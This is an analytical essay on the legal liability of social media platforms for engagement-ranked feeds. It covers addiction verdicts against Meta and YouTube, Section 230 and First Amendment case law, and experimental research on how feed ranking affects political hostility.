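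Meta has since changed its ranking of politics in both directions. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said Meta cut the weight on predicted comments and shares in 2021 because the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Meta reduced political content more than it disclosed at the time, according to Journal reporting on Election Law Blog, but did not stop recommending it entirely. It partly reversed this policy in January 2025, when Kaplan, by then its head of global affairs, announced that it would recommend more political content to people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. Zuckerberg said users were asking for politics again. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme at the same time, so part of Rosen's list is out of date.

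Federal courts generally don't let claimants use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove the defendant's fault, because that would discourage improvements. A claimant who was hurt in 2019 might therefore be unable to rely on Meta's 2021 change. The rule does not protect a company that later undoes an improvement. For someone injured after January 2025, Backstrom's explanation is evidence that Meta had already decided engagement was a bad guide to political posts. Meta would reply that it reversed the change because its users' preferences had changed, and a jury would want to see which tests it ran before doing so.

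### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

No jury has yet considered the documents on division, but one in Los Angeles considered similar documents about addiction in early 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., said that she had started using YouTube at six and that compulsive use of YouTube and Instagram had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, for designing their services negligently and failing to warn of the dangers. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

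Her lawyers used one set of documents to prove a wish to attract children and another to prove what senior staff knew about harm. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that one Meta document set out the need to attract children as "tweens" in order to "win big with teens", and that another showed 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Neither set would have been enough alone, because toy companies also want children as customers and many companies know that their products hurt some people.

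Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The companies also disputed that their products had caused the harm. They pointed to K.G.M.'s medical records, which described abuse at home, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. According to *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), YouTube argued that it resembled television more than social media, and that K.G.M. had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average since they began in 2020. K.G.M. had to show only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Because of Section 230, the judge told the jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

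After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent on 25 March 2026. It voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages and how to divide them, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Nine of twelve jurors is the minimum California requires. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice means either conduct intended to injure the claimant or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' rights or safety. Claimants must prove the required state of mind by clear and convincing evidence, which judges tell jurors means showing that it is highly probable.

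The *Verdict Form* asked the jury whether each company had "acted with malice, oppression, or fraud", and the jury answered yes for both. The answers do not show which of the three the jurors had in mind. They also do not show that the jurors thought anyone wanted to hurt K.G.M., since the jurors could answer yes without agreeing on that.

The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the verdict. YouTube argued that no evidence showed that it "actually believed its service was harming youth" and went ahead regardless, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). This is the right objection, because a company can't consciously disregard a risk it doesn't believe exists.

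Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict on 9 June. K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her ruling in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). She found substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of its young users, and evidence "suggesting that YouTube prioritized its own profits" over their safety. The passage on YouTube is weaker evidence of its state of mind, since a company can put profit first without believing that it is doing harm. A judge reviewing a verdict in this way asks whether the evidence could support it, not whether she would have reached it herself. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would also appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

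### New Mexico and the Oakland settlement

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe children were on its platforms, including from sexual predators, and had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason (2026). Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026) reports that the verdict was based on the state's Unfair Practices Act.

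That statute covers misleading statements a business knowingly makes, but New Mexico's supreme court has long read "knowingly" to include speakers who should have known their statements were misleading. The state could therefore prove deception without showing that anybody meant to harm a child. In a second phase, a judge decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal wrong of interfering with the health or safety of the community at large. In August 2026 the court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to young people. That brought the total to $942 million, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). Meta had said it would appeal the jury's verdict.

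The largest case was brought by 29 states over harm to young users, in federal court in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in June 2026 to end it before trial, and her order addresses whose knowledge counts. Meta argued that 13 of the states' laws require some kind of knowing falsehood, and that a colleague's belief does not count as the speaker's knowledge. There was evidence that the speakers themselves knew, so the judge did not need to combine different employees' knowledge. Staff had emailed research on compulsive use to Zuckerberg in 2019, and when a lawyer asked him whether Meta knew that such use was "a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users", he answered yes.

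The states compared this evidence with Meta's public statements. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "wanting something to be addictive" played no part in its design process, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress that he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive. Meta argued that many of the disputed statements were opinions or slogans, and that its statements to Congress were legally protected. The judge thought a jury could find otherwise, partly because there was evidence that Meta had repeated its statements to Congress in campaigns aimed at the public. She also found enough evidence of guilty knowledge to meet "the highest standard set by state law". A judge has to read the evidence in the states' favour at that stage, so she was not ruling that Meta had lied.

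The trial opened on 18 August with an advisory jury, whose view would not have bound the judge. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta put profit before safety. The states' lawyers then questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature Meta had promoted as a safeguard but few teenagers used. On 26 August the parties announced a settlement of about $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. She also raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. When companies claim that privilege too broadly, it is harder for claimants to prove what executives knew.

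Meta may pay less than the headline figure, because about $5.3 billion will reach the states only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount, as Ortutay reports. Even the full sum, spread over ten years, is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, reports that the agreement also forbids further deceptive statements about safety features, appoints an independent auditor and gives young users the option of a feed without personalised ranking. The settlement left no verdict, and federal courts don't allow claimants to use a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid.

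### From addiction to polarisation

The documents on division resemble those that persuaded the Los Angeles jury. One employee wrote that Facebook's algorithms exploit an attraction to divisiveness, and another that its product exploits weaknesses in human psychology. In both cases senior people received the research and weighed it against engagement. A jury that found conscious disregard of teenagers' safety on such evidence might also find conscious disregard in a case about division.

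The law of malice refers to disregard of other people's rights or safety, whereas most of the research on division concerned angry posts, false stories and the tactics of political parties. Lee's work on extremist groups comes closest to addressing physical danger. A victim of violence would have to show that managers connected the findings to a risk of attacks, and the published documents contain little evidence of this outside a few countries, such as Myanmar, that Facebook had singled out for special measures.

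Proving intent to polarise would also require evidence of what the feed promoted. Jurors can decide whether endless scrolling is addictive without looking at a single post, but they can't decide whether a feed promotes hostility to a political party without knowing its content. Judge Kuhl upheld the verdict because K.G.M. had blamed features, such as endless feeds, that held her attention "regardless of the particular content", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Before the Oakland trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had likewise limited the states' claims about harmful design to image filters, tools for limiting time and Instagram's multiple accounts, which excluded ranking.

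No jury has found that a company set out to polarise its users. The Los Angeles jury did not have to find that Meta or YouTube set out to addict anyone, so the case is a better model for claims of conscious disregard than for claims of purpose. Someone suing over a recent feed would need more recent documents than Haugen's. The obvious ones to request are the tests Meta ran before it restored political content in January 2025, and any record of how its executives expected the change to affect users as well as engagement.

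## Immunity and free speech

Claimants must survive a motion to dismiss before they can obtain a company's internal tests, and the best-known claims about divisive feeds have failed at that point. The usual obstacle is Section 230, but platforms also argue that the First Amendment protects the way they rank posts. Evidence of intent tends to weaken the Section 230 defence and strengthen the First Amendment one.

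### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 after a New York court ruled against Prodigy, an early online service, in a defamation case. The Fourth Circuit recounted this history in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), a case about the Charleston church shooting. New York law held a distributor, such as a bookshop, responsible for a defamatory text only if it knew what the text contained, but held a publisher responsible regardless. The New York court classed Prodigy as a publisher because it screened the messages on its bulletin boards. A service that left everything up would have had a lower risk of liability, and Congress did not want the law to punish moderation.

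The Ninth Circuit applies the statute through a test it set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Section 230 bars a claim if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or app;
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information at issue came from someone else.

At the publisher step, judges ask what duty the company allegedly broke, whatever the claim is called. If the company could have complied only by reviewing, editing or removing other people's posts, the claim fails. Barnes got round this in part by alleging that Yahoo had promised to take down fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted. The court let her pursue that claim because the promise was Yahoo's own.

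### The Rohingya case, step by step

Nobody in *Doe 1 v. Meta* disputed that Facebook was an interactive computer service. The plaintiffs argued that their claim did not treat Facebook as a publisher because it was about product design, and they named three defects. They alleged that Facebook gave users "social rewards" (likes, shares and comments) for writing extreme posts, that its algorithm spread those posts, and that people could post in Burmese but could not report a post in Burmese.

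The Ninth Circuit treated the rewards and the amplification as one theory, since engagement moves posts up the feed and a higher position brings them more engagement. Under the court's earlier decisions, matching users with content is publishing, even if they never asked for it.

The missing reporting tool may have been the Rohingya plaintiffs' best argument. In 2025 the same court had let a claim about Twitter's reporting tools go ahead, reasoning that requiring such tools does not treat a service as a publisher. But the plaintiffs mentioned the issue once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so they forfeited it.

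Calling Facebook a product did not help the Rohingya plaintiffs. They relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents of teenagers killed in a high-speed crash said that the filter encouraged reckless driving. That danger came from the filter itself and would have existed even if nobody had ever posted anything. The Rohingya plaintiffs blamed what other people had written, and the judges thought that calling Facebook a product only obscured this.

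At the last step, a service loses protection if it materially contributed to the unlawful content. The standard example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a flatmate-finding site required users to answer questions about, for example, their sex and sexual orientation. Facebook, by contrast, had given users the equivalent of an empty text box. The judges found no plausible allegation that its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others, or that Meta had selected violence-prone users to write them.

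This looks like an invitation to later claimants to produce evidence of a deliberate preference, but that evidence might not be enough. The judges also required a contribution to whatever made the posts unlawful, and moving a post up the feed does not change its content. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), users alleged that Meta had sought out scam advertisers because they were profitable, and the Ninth Circuit still found no material contribution. Claims about polarisation have a further problem. An attack on a political party is usually lawful, so there is usually no illegality for the platform to contribute to.

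### Judges who disagreed with their own precedent

All three judges joined the ruling, and each wrote or joined a concurrence arguing that the Ninth Circuit had interpreted Section 230 too broadly.

Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit publishing to its traditional activities, such as deciding whether to print, withdraw or alter something. In her view, a service that recommends posts or introduces users to each other acts more like a direct marketer or a matchmaker. If precedent had allowed it, she would have held that Section 230 did not protect Meta in this case, and she would apply the same rule to every kind of recommendation algorithm.

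Judge Ryan Nelson, who also wrote the main opinion, agreed that the court had "over-read" the statute but preferred to correct the error in a case where a platform had boosted posts because of its own "value-laden editorial choices". He considered Facebook's 2009 algorithm primitive and not tailored to individual users, though Berzon pointed out that the complaint alleged some personalisation. He also doubted that Facebook is a "product" and expected the claims to fail under California law even without Section 230.

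The plaintiffs asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Whatever the outcome of that request, another panel still applied the court's reading of the statute in November, when it rejected the trafficking victim's claim about recommendations in *Doe v. Facebook*.

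The Rohingya case is also an awkward one for changing the law. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends a broad reading of Section 230, notes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the trial judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs sued too late, not because of Section 230. The appeals judges never said this was wrong, so the plaintiffs could win on Section 230 and still lose the case.

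### Force and M.P.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had reached a similar result in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives sued Facebook for recommending Hamas's content to people likely to be interested in it. The majority held that connecting speakers, content and readers is an essential result of publishing. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook delivers a message of its own when it analyses users' data and suggests a friend or group. Berzon and Nelson both rely on his opinion.

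In *M.P. v. Meta*, the Fourth Circuit compared Facebook's ranking of posts for engagement to newspaper editors putting the stories they expect to sell the paper above the fold. A newspaper remains a publisher when it does this, and the judges saw no difference in kind when Facebook does it with an algorithm. They also thought the claim was inseparable from content, because the murdered pastor's daughter could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of post over another.

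Judge Allison Rushing, dissenting in part, agreed with the majority about the feed. She noted that the court's precedent protects a service from liability for publishing other people's content, whatever the service knew or intended. So in that circuit, even a signed memo proposing to make users hate the other party would not remove a service's immunity for ranking users' posts.

She disagreed with the majority about group recommendations. Facebook wrote the phrase "Groups You Should Join", and in her view a recommendation to join an extremist group is Facebook's own speech. She pointed to the allegation that Facebook's tools caused 64% of extremist group joins, a figure from the company's 2016 presentation. The majority answered that the complaint did not allege that Dylann Roof had seen the phrase or joined a group because of it, and expressed no opinion on whether Section 230 covers such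 recommendations. The question is therefore still open in that court, and it concerns the feature for which the internal evidence is strongest.

The majority also held, in the alternative, that the complaint did not connect Roof's use of Facebook to the murders, which alone would have ended the case. Rushing thought causation was a close question and would have sent the negligence claims back to the trial judge. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2025.

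### Ranking as the platform's own speech

The most serious challenge to these rulings comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 restricting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the laws violated the platforms' freedom of speech. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority wrote that a platform makes "expressive choices", much as a newspaper editor does, when it uses its own standards to decide which posts a feed will show and in what order.

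The majority did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a person who removes a post as hateful expresses a view, but an algorithm that gives each user more of whatever they clicked on last may not express anything. Justice Samuel Alito, also writing separately, considered most of the majority's discussion nonbinding because the Court had not ruled on whether either law was valid.

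Within two months of *Moody*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, applied the decision to Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of a "Blackout Challenge" in which people choked themselves. She died attempting it, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if TikTok's selection of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, it is also its own expression under Section 230, which protects only information that comes from someone else. The judges limited the ruling to videos that TikTok had promoted unasked, and said that TikTok might have been more like a store of other people's content if the girl had searched for the challenge.

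Platforms can argue that claims over ranking fail either way. If ranking is publishing other people's posts, Section 230 bars the claim, and if it is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment does. A New York appeals court accepted this argument in 2025 in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case over a racist mass shooting. *Anderson* rejects the Section 230 half, because a company that calls ranking its own speech when Florida regulates it cannot call it other people's speech when a parent sues.

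Goldman calls this a confusion. On this view, choosing and arranging other people's work is what publishers do, and it doesn't make the work theirs. The selection in an anthology belongs to the editor, for example, but the poems still belong to the poets. Nelson conceded that the two legal questions are distinct, although he found *Anderson* persuasive.

The anthology shows that *Anderson*'s conclusion doesn't follow from *Moody*, since a feed can be the platform's expression and still consist of other people's information. But it doesn't prove Goldman's conclusion either, because the statute's wording leaves room for a claim about the selection alone, if the claimant can show that the selection did harm that merely making the posts available would not have done. That is plausible for a ten-year-old who would never have looked for the videos.

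A claimant who gets past Section 230 in this way must still overcome the First Amendment. Ordinary publishers have no immunity for their own words, yet they seldom lose lawsuits over what readers do with them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two people who relied on it became seriously ill. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), another appeals court overturned a verdict against a magazine after a 14-year-old died imitating a dangerous practice it had described. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects advocacy of lawbreaking unless it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A post claiming that the other party is ruining the country falls well outside that exception.

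### Why proof of intent cuts both ways

Suppose the canvasser who sued the invented firm finds an email in which the head of product wrote, "Push the attacks on the other party, they keep people here." The email helps the canvasser argue against Section 230 immunity, because the firm can no longer call its feed a neutral tool and a judge who shares Nelson's view might treat the ranking as the firm's own message.

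The firm would then argue instead that it made an editorial choice about political content, as partisan newspapers and cable channels do. Many of them want their audience to despise the other side, and the First Amendment protects them whether they do it out of conviction or for money. The email proves an intent to polarise, but it also makes the firm look more like these publishers.

If the evidence shows instead that nobody at the firm cared what the posts were about, its free speech claim is at its weakest, because the feed falls into the category that *Moody* left open. But the firm can then argue, as Meta did in the Rohingya case, that it treated every post alike.

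| What the evidence shows | Section 230 defence | Free speech defence |
|---|---|---|
| The formula ignores content, and nobody knew its effect | Strong | Weak, on the question *Moody* left open |
| The formula ignores content, but managers knew it favoured hostile posts and kept it | Still strong in most courts | Weak, unless keeping it counts as an editorial choice |
| Managers promoted hostile posts to hold attention | Weaker, but still strong in the Fourth Circuit | Fairly strong |
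| Managers promoted attacks on one party because they agreed with them | Weakest | Strongest |

In the Fourth Circuit, the email would do nothing against Section 230, and in the Ninth, *Calise* suggests it would do little. A claimant who relied on it in either circuit would strengthen the firm's free speech defence for almost no gain. The email would help much more in the Third Circuit, because *Anderson* treats expressive ranking as outside Section 230. However, the claimant would have won that point by arguing that the ranking is the firm's speech, and could hardly deny it when the firm raised the First Amendment.

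Evidence that a firm knew of an effect without preferring it is probably more useful. The invented firm's test gave it that kind of knowledge. Such knowledge might be enough for substantial certainty, at least about the hostility, and it does not obviously turn a formula that ignores content into a message. The claimant would then need a court to accept Berzon's view that recommending is not publishing, and to hold that a purely behavioural feed expresses nothing. Neither position is settled law, but they are consistent, and together they would defeat both the immunity and free speech defences.

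Few real feeds rank posts purely on user behaviour. X's 2023 code favoured paying subscribers, and Meta has repeatedly raised or lowered the prominence of politics in its feeds. A company can cite such choices in its defence as evidence of editorial judgement. The claimant would reply that the harm came from the engagement weights, which had no editorial purpose, and a court would have to decide whether it can examine one part of a ranking score separately from the rest.

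Even if a court decided that the formula was not expression, it might hesitate to enforce the rule the claimant wants. Holding a company liable for making users dislike a political party would penalise speech for its political effect on readers, which American courts almost never allow. By contrast, a court can ban a speed filter without considering anyone's opinions.

### Separating design from content

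Claimants in the addiction cases have avoided much of this by leaving the posts out of their claims. In *Commonwealth v. Meta*, decided on 10 April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court let the state sue over features of Instagram that allegedly addict young people. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the alleged harm came from Meta's design of the platform, not from the content it published, according to *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge in K.G.M.'s trial made a similar distinction when she told jurors to disregard what K.G.M. had watched.

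Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that a platform's design features cannot be separated from its publishing decisions. A newspaper makes a publishing decision when it chooses whether to run a story, and also when it chooses whether to put the story on the front page, how large to make the headline and whether to continue the story on a later page. Goldman sees Instagram's timing of new posts, one of the features at issue, the same way. Other critics add that nobody would stay up scrolling through an endless feed of drying paint, so the harm must come from the posts.

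The drying-paint objection shows only that a feed needs interesting posts to be addictive, not that anything is wrong with the posts. The Fourth Circuit, which is not known for hostility to platforms, already makes this distinction. Under its precedent, Section 230 applies only if the claim rests on the "improper content" of the information, and it is not enough that the harm would not have occurred without publication. Goldman's newspaper objection is stronger, because the statute forbids treating a service as a publisher without specifying which of a publisher's decisions this covers. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a law firm's note on the ruling, reports that many courts do not share the Massachusetts view.

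A simple test is whether the feature would still cause harm if the posts were harmless but held attention equally well. The speed filter would still be dangerous, and a teenager could still stay up until three in the morning scrolling through pottery videos. But if the Rohingya conspiracy stories had all been recipes, the feed would have had no hatred to spread. Claims about polarisation fail this test, so they would face a Section 230 defence even under the Massachusetts approach.

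A claimant could try to save the argument by challenging the ranking weights. The firm's duty would be to stop counting a comment as 15 likes, and it could comply without reading any posts. That fits the test in *Barnes*, which asks what the duty requires the company to do. But to show that the weight was dangerous, the claimant would have to prove which posts it promoted and how they affected readers, and M.P.'s claim failed because it depended on content in this way.

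Plaintiffs can more easily sue over a company's own statements. In *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit barred product liability claims against an anonymous messaging app but let the plaintiffs sue over its unkept promise to unmask bullies. A firm that knowingly made false statements about its feed's effects would be open to the same kind of claim.

### Trials before appeals

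Meta has also argued that Section 230 should protect it from having to stand trial. It appealed against a ruling that let many of the addiction claims in federal court proceed. On 10 August 2026, when there were about 2,400 of these lawsuits, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal, holding that the statute can be a defence to liability but gives no immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company that loses its motion to dismiss must therefore usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 bars the addiction claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

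The ruling helps anyone trying to prove a state of mind, because discovery comes before trial and Meta could have delayed it for years had it been able to appeal first. But a small service with a good defence may be unable to afford the litigation it needs to reach an appeal. The ruling doesn't help claimants like the Rohingya, whose cases end at the motion to dismiss.

The Supreme Court has so far avoided deciding whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. It heard a case about YouTube's recommendations, *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but decided it without interpreting Section 230. In May 2026 it declined to review a ruling that found X immune, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026).

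On 7 August 2026, Meta petitioned the US Supreme Court (No. 26-185) to overturn a Nevada ruling that let the state pursue its addiction claims, arguing that both Section 230 and the First Amendment bar them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). Nevada then joined the August settlement, from which it could receive $255.9 million, as This Is Reno reported. If the settlement also ends the state's own lawsuit, the justices will have nothing left to decide in that case. Later that month, Meta filed a second petition, over the Massachusetts ruling, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). Because that ruling depends on separating design from content, a decision on it could settle whether Section 230 bars the addiction claims without settling whether it bars claims over a feed that promotes hostility.

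## What experiments have measured

A claimant who overcomes the immunity and free speech defences still has to show that the feed changed people. A feed ranked for engagement could show users more hostile posts without making them more hostile, so the two effects need separate evidence. Researchers have fairly good evidence of the first effect, at least for Twitter in 2023. Several large experiments detected no change in users' own hostility, and the researchers who did find a change found a small one.

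Many experiments report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, so readers can compare surveys that use different scales. If the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other has a standard deviation of 40 points, as in the hypothetical firm's survey, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is two points.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

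The best-known experiments were a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and is the simplest alternative to a ranked feed. They moved a random group of consenting users to it for three months and left the rest on the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform, Facebook and Instagram.

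People on the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. The surveys showed no significant difference in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

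This result is direct evidence against a claimant who proposes a chronological feed as the safer design. It is weaker evidence against the claim that hostile posts make people hostile, because the chronological feed reduced incivility but also added political content and unreliable sources, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out.

A second team from the collaboration tested the idea that echo chambers make people hostile because they hear mostly from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For about half of them, the researchers pushed down all content from friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software classed as sharing the user's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of what these users saw,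 against 54% in the control group.

The researchers then compared the two groups on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation. Seven of the eight differences, affective polarisation among them, were 0.03 standard deviations or less, and none was significant. Nyhan and colleagues were confident in ruling out effects of 0.12 or more, or almost five points if the standard deviation were 40, which does not exclude an effect the size of the invented firm's. However, they also calculated that their sample could detect a shift in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so a two-point effect would probably have shown up.

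The experiment cut back like-minded sources for Facebook users for three months, but it hardly altered how much hostility they saw. The average user in the control group saw 267 items a day, about eight of them uncivil, and the change removed roughly one of those eight. The result is strong evidence that the cutback did not make users less hostile, but poor evidence about a feed that promotes attacks on the other party, since those attacks could come from any source.

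UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a paper the collaboration published in Science Advances in July. The paper found that most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and that removing those sources did not measurably change users' beliefs. The commentary warns that technology companies may use the paper to clear themselves. A company could fairly cite it against a claim about misinformation, but it has less bearing on hostility, which true stories and plain insults can also provoke.

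### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for temporary changes that Facebook made to its ranking around the election. Facebook made 63 of these "break glass" changes, starting around the beginning of November 2020, according to India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook's Algorithm and Election Misinformation*. Facebook designed them to make untrustworthy election news less visible.

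A chronological feed does not depend on ranking, so the changes would mainly have affected Facebook's ranked feed, which the researchers used for comparison. For roughly the second half of the experiment, that feed contained unusually little untrustworthy content. This matters most for the finding that the ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, which may not have been true a few months earlier.

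Science published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original authors, according to Courthouse News. Because the assignment was random, the study is a sound comparison of the two feeds as Facebook ran them that autumn, but the emergency changes make it harder to apply to any other period. Facebook can't easily use it to defend its ranking in 2018, for example, when comments counted heavily and the emergency measures did not exist.

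The episode also helps claimants, because a company that has once shown users less of a certain kind of content will find it hard to argue that it had no way to do so. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, concluded that platforms can limit misinformation by modifying their algorithms "but may not have financial incentives to do so".

### What engagement ranking shows people

The most direct evidence that engagement ranking favours hostile posts comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated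 all the tweets in random order.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose were more partisan and expressed more hostility towards political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranking raised expressed anger by 0.75 standard deviations. Labelling the same tweets with the AI model GPT-4 gave similar results, so the difference does not depend on readers being quick to take offence.

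The ratings also weaken the common defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. Overall, users valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological political tweets. People evidently reacted to political posts they would rather not have seen.

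Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. A claimant who proposes ranking by stated preference as the better design would have to address this finding. The feed did much better when it favoured tweets without hostility among those the user liked equally.

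The evidence covers only the top ten tweets, at one moment, for a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. X has since changed its ranking weights. A plaintiff who used Twitter in early 2023 could rely on the evidence to show what the ranking promoted, but one suing over a 2026 feed would need a new audit.

Readers also said that the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. They answered for each tweet just after reading it, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

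### What hostile posts do to readers

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which Science published in 2025 under another title, tested whether the ranking of posts in a feed affects affective polarisation. The researchers left X's ranking in place and moved only the hostile posts. As each participant's feed loaded, a language model flagged posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

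The study ran in July and August 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each person took part for ten days, with no changes to their feed for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the treated group's feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the user's politics.

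Participants rated the opposing political party on a feeling thermometer before the experiment and on the day after it ended. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 points warmer than the control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. The first effect plausibly lies anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 points, and the second between 0.17 and 4.79. Stanford (2025) compares the two-point improvement to about three years of change among the American public.

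Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder, by about four or five points out of 100, in surveys shown in the feed. By the end of the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in these emotions. The coldness towards the other party outlasted the anger, but nobody knows for how long, because the last survey came only a day later.

An experiment that moved posts in X feeds is good evidence that hostile posts can make people feel colder towards the other party. It did not measure the effect of X's own ranking, because the researchers chose which posts to move. They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is typical, engagement ranking may increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics, and a company could say that it promoted politics rather than hostility.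 However, Milli and colleagues found that ranked political tweets were much angrier than chronological ones, which is evidence against that explanation.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. However, a loss of 1% or 2%, which would matter a great deal to X, could easily go undetected in a sample of about 1,250 people, so the result would not prove a claimant's argument that a safer design does not reduce engagement.

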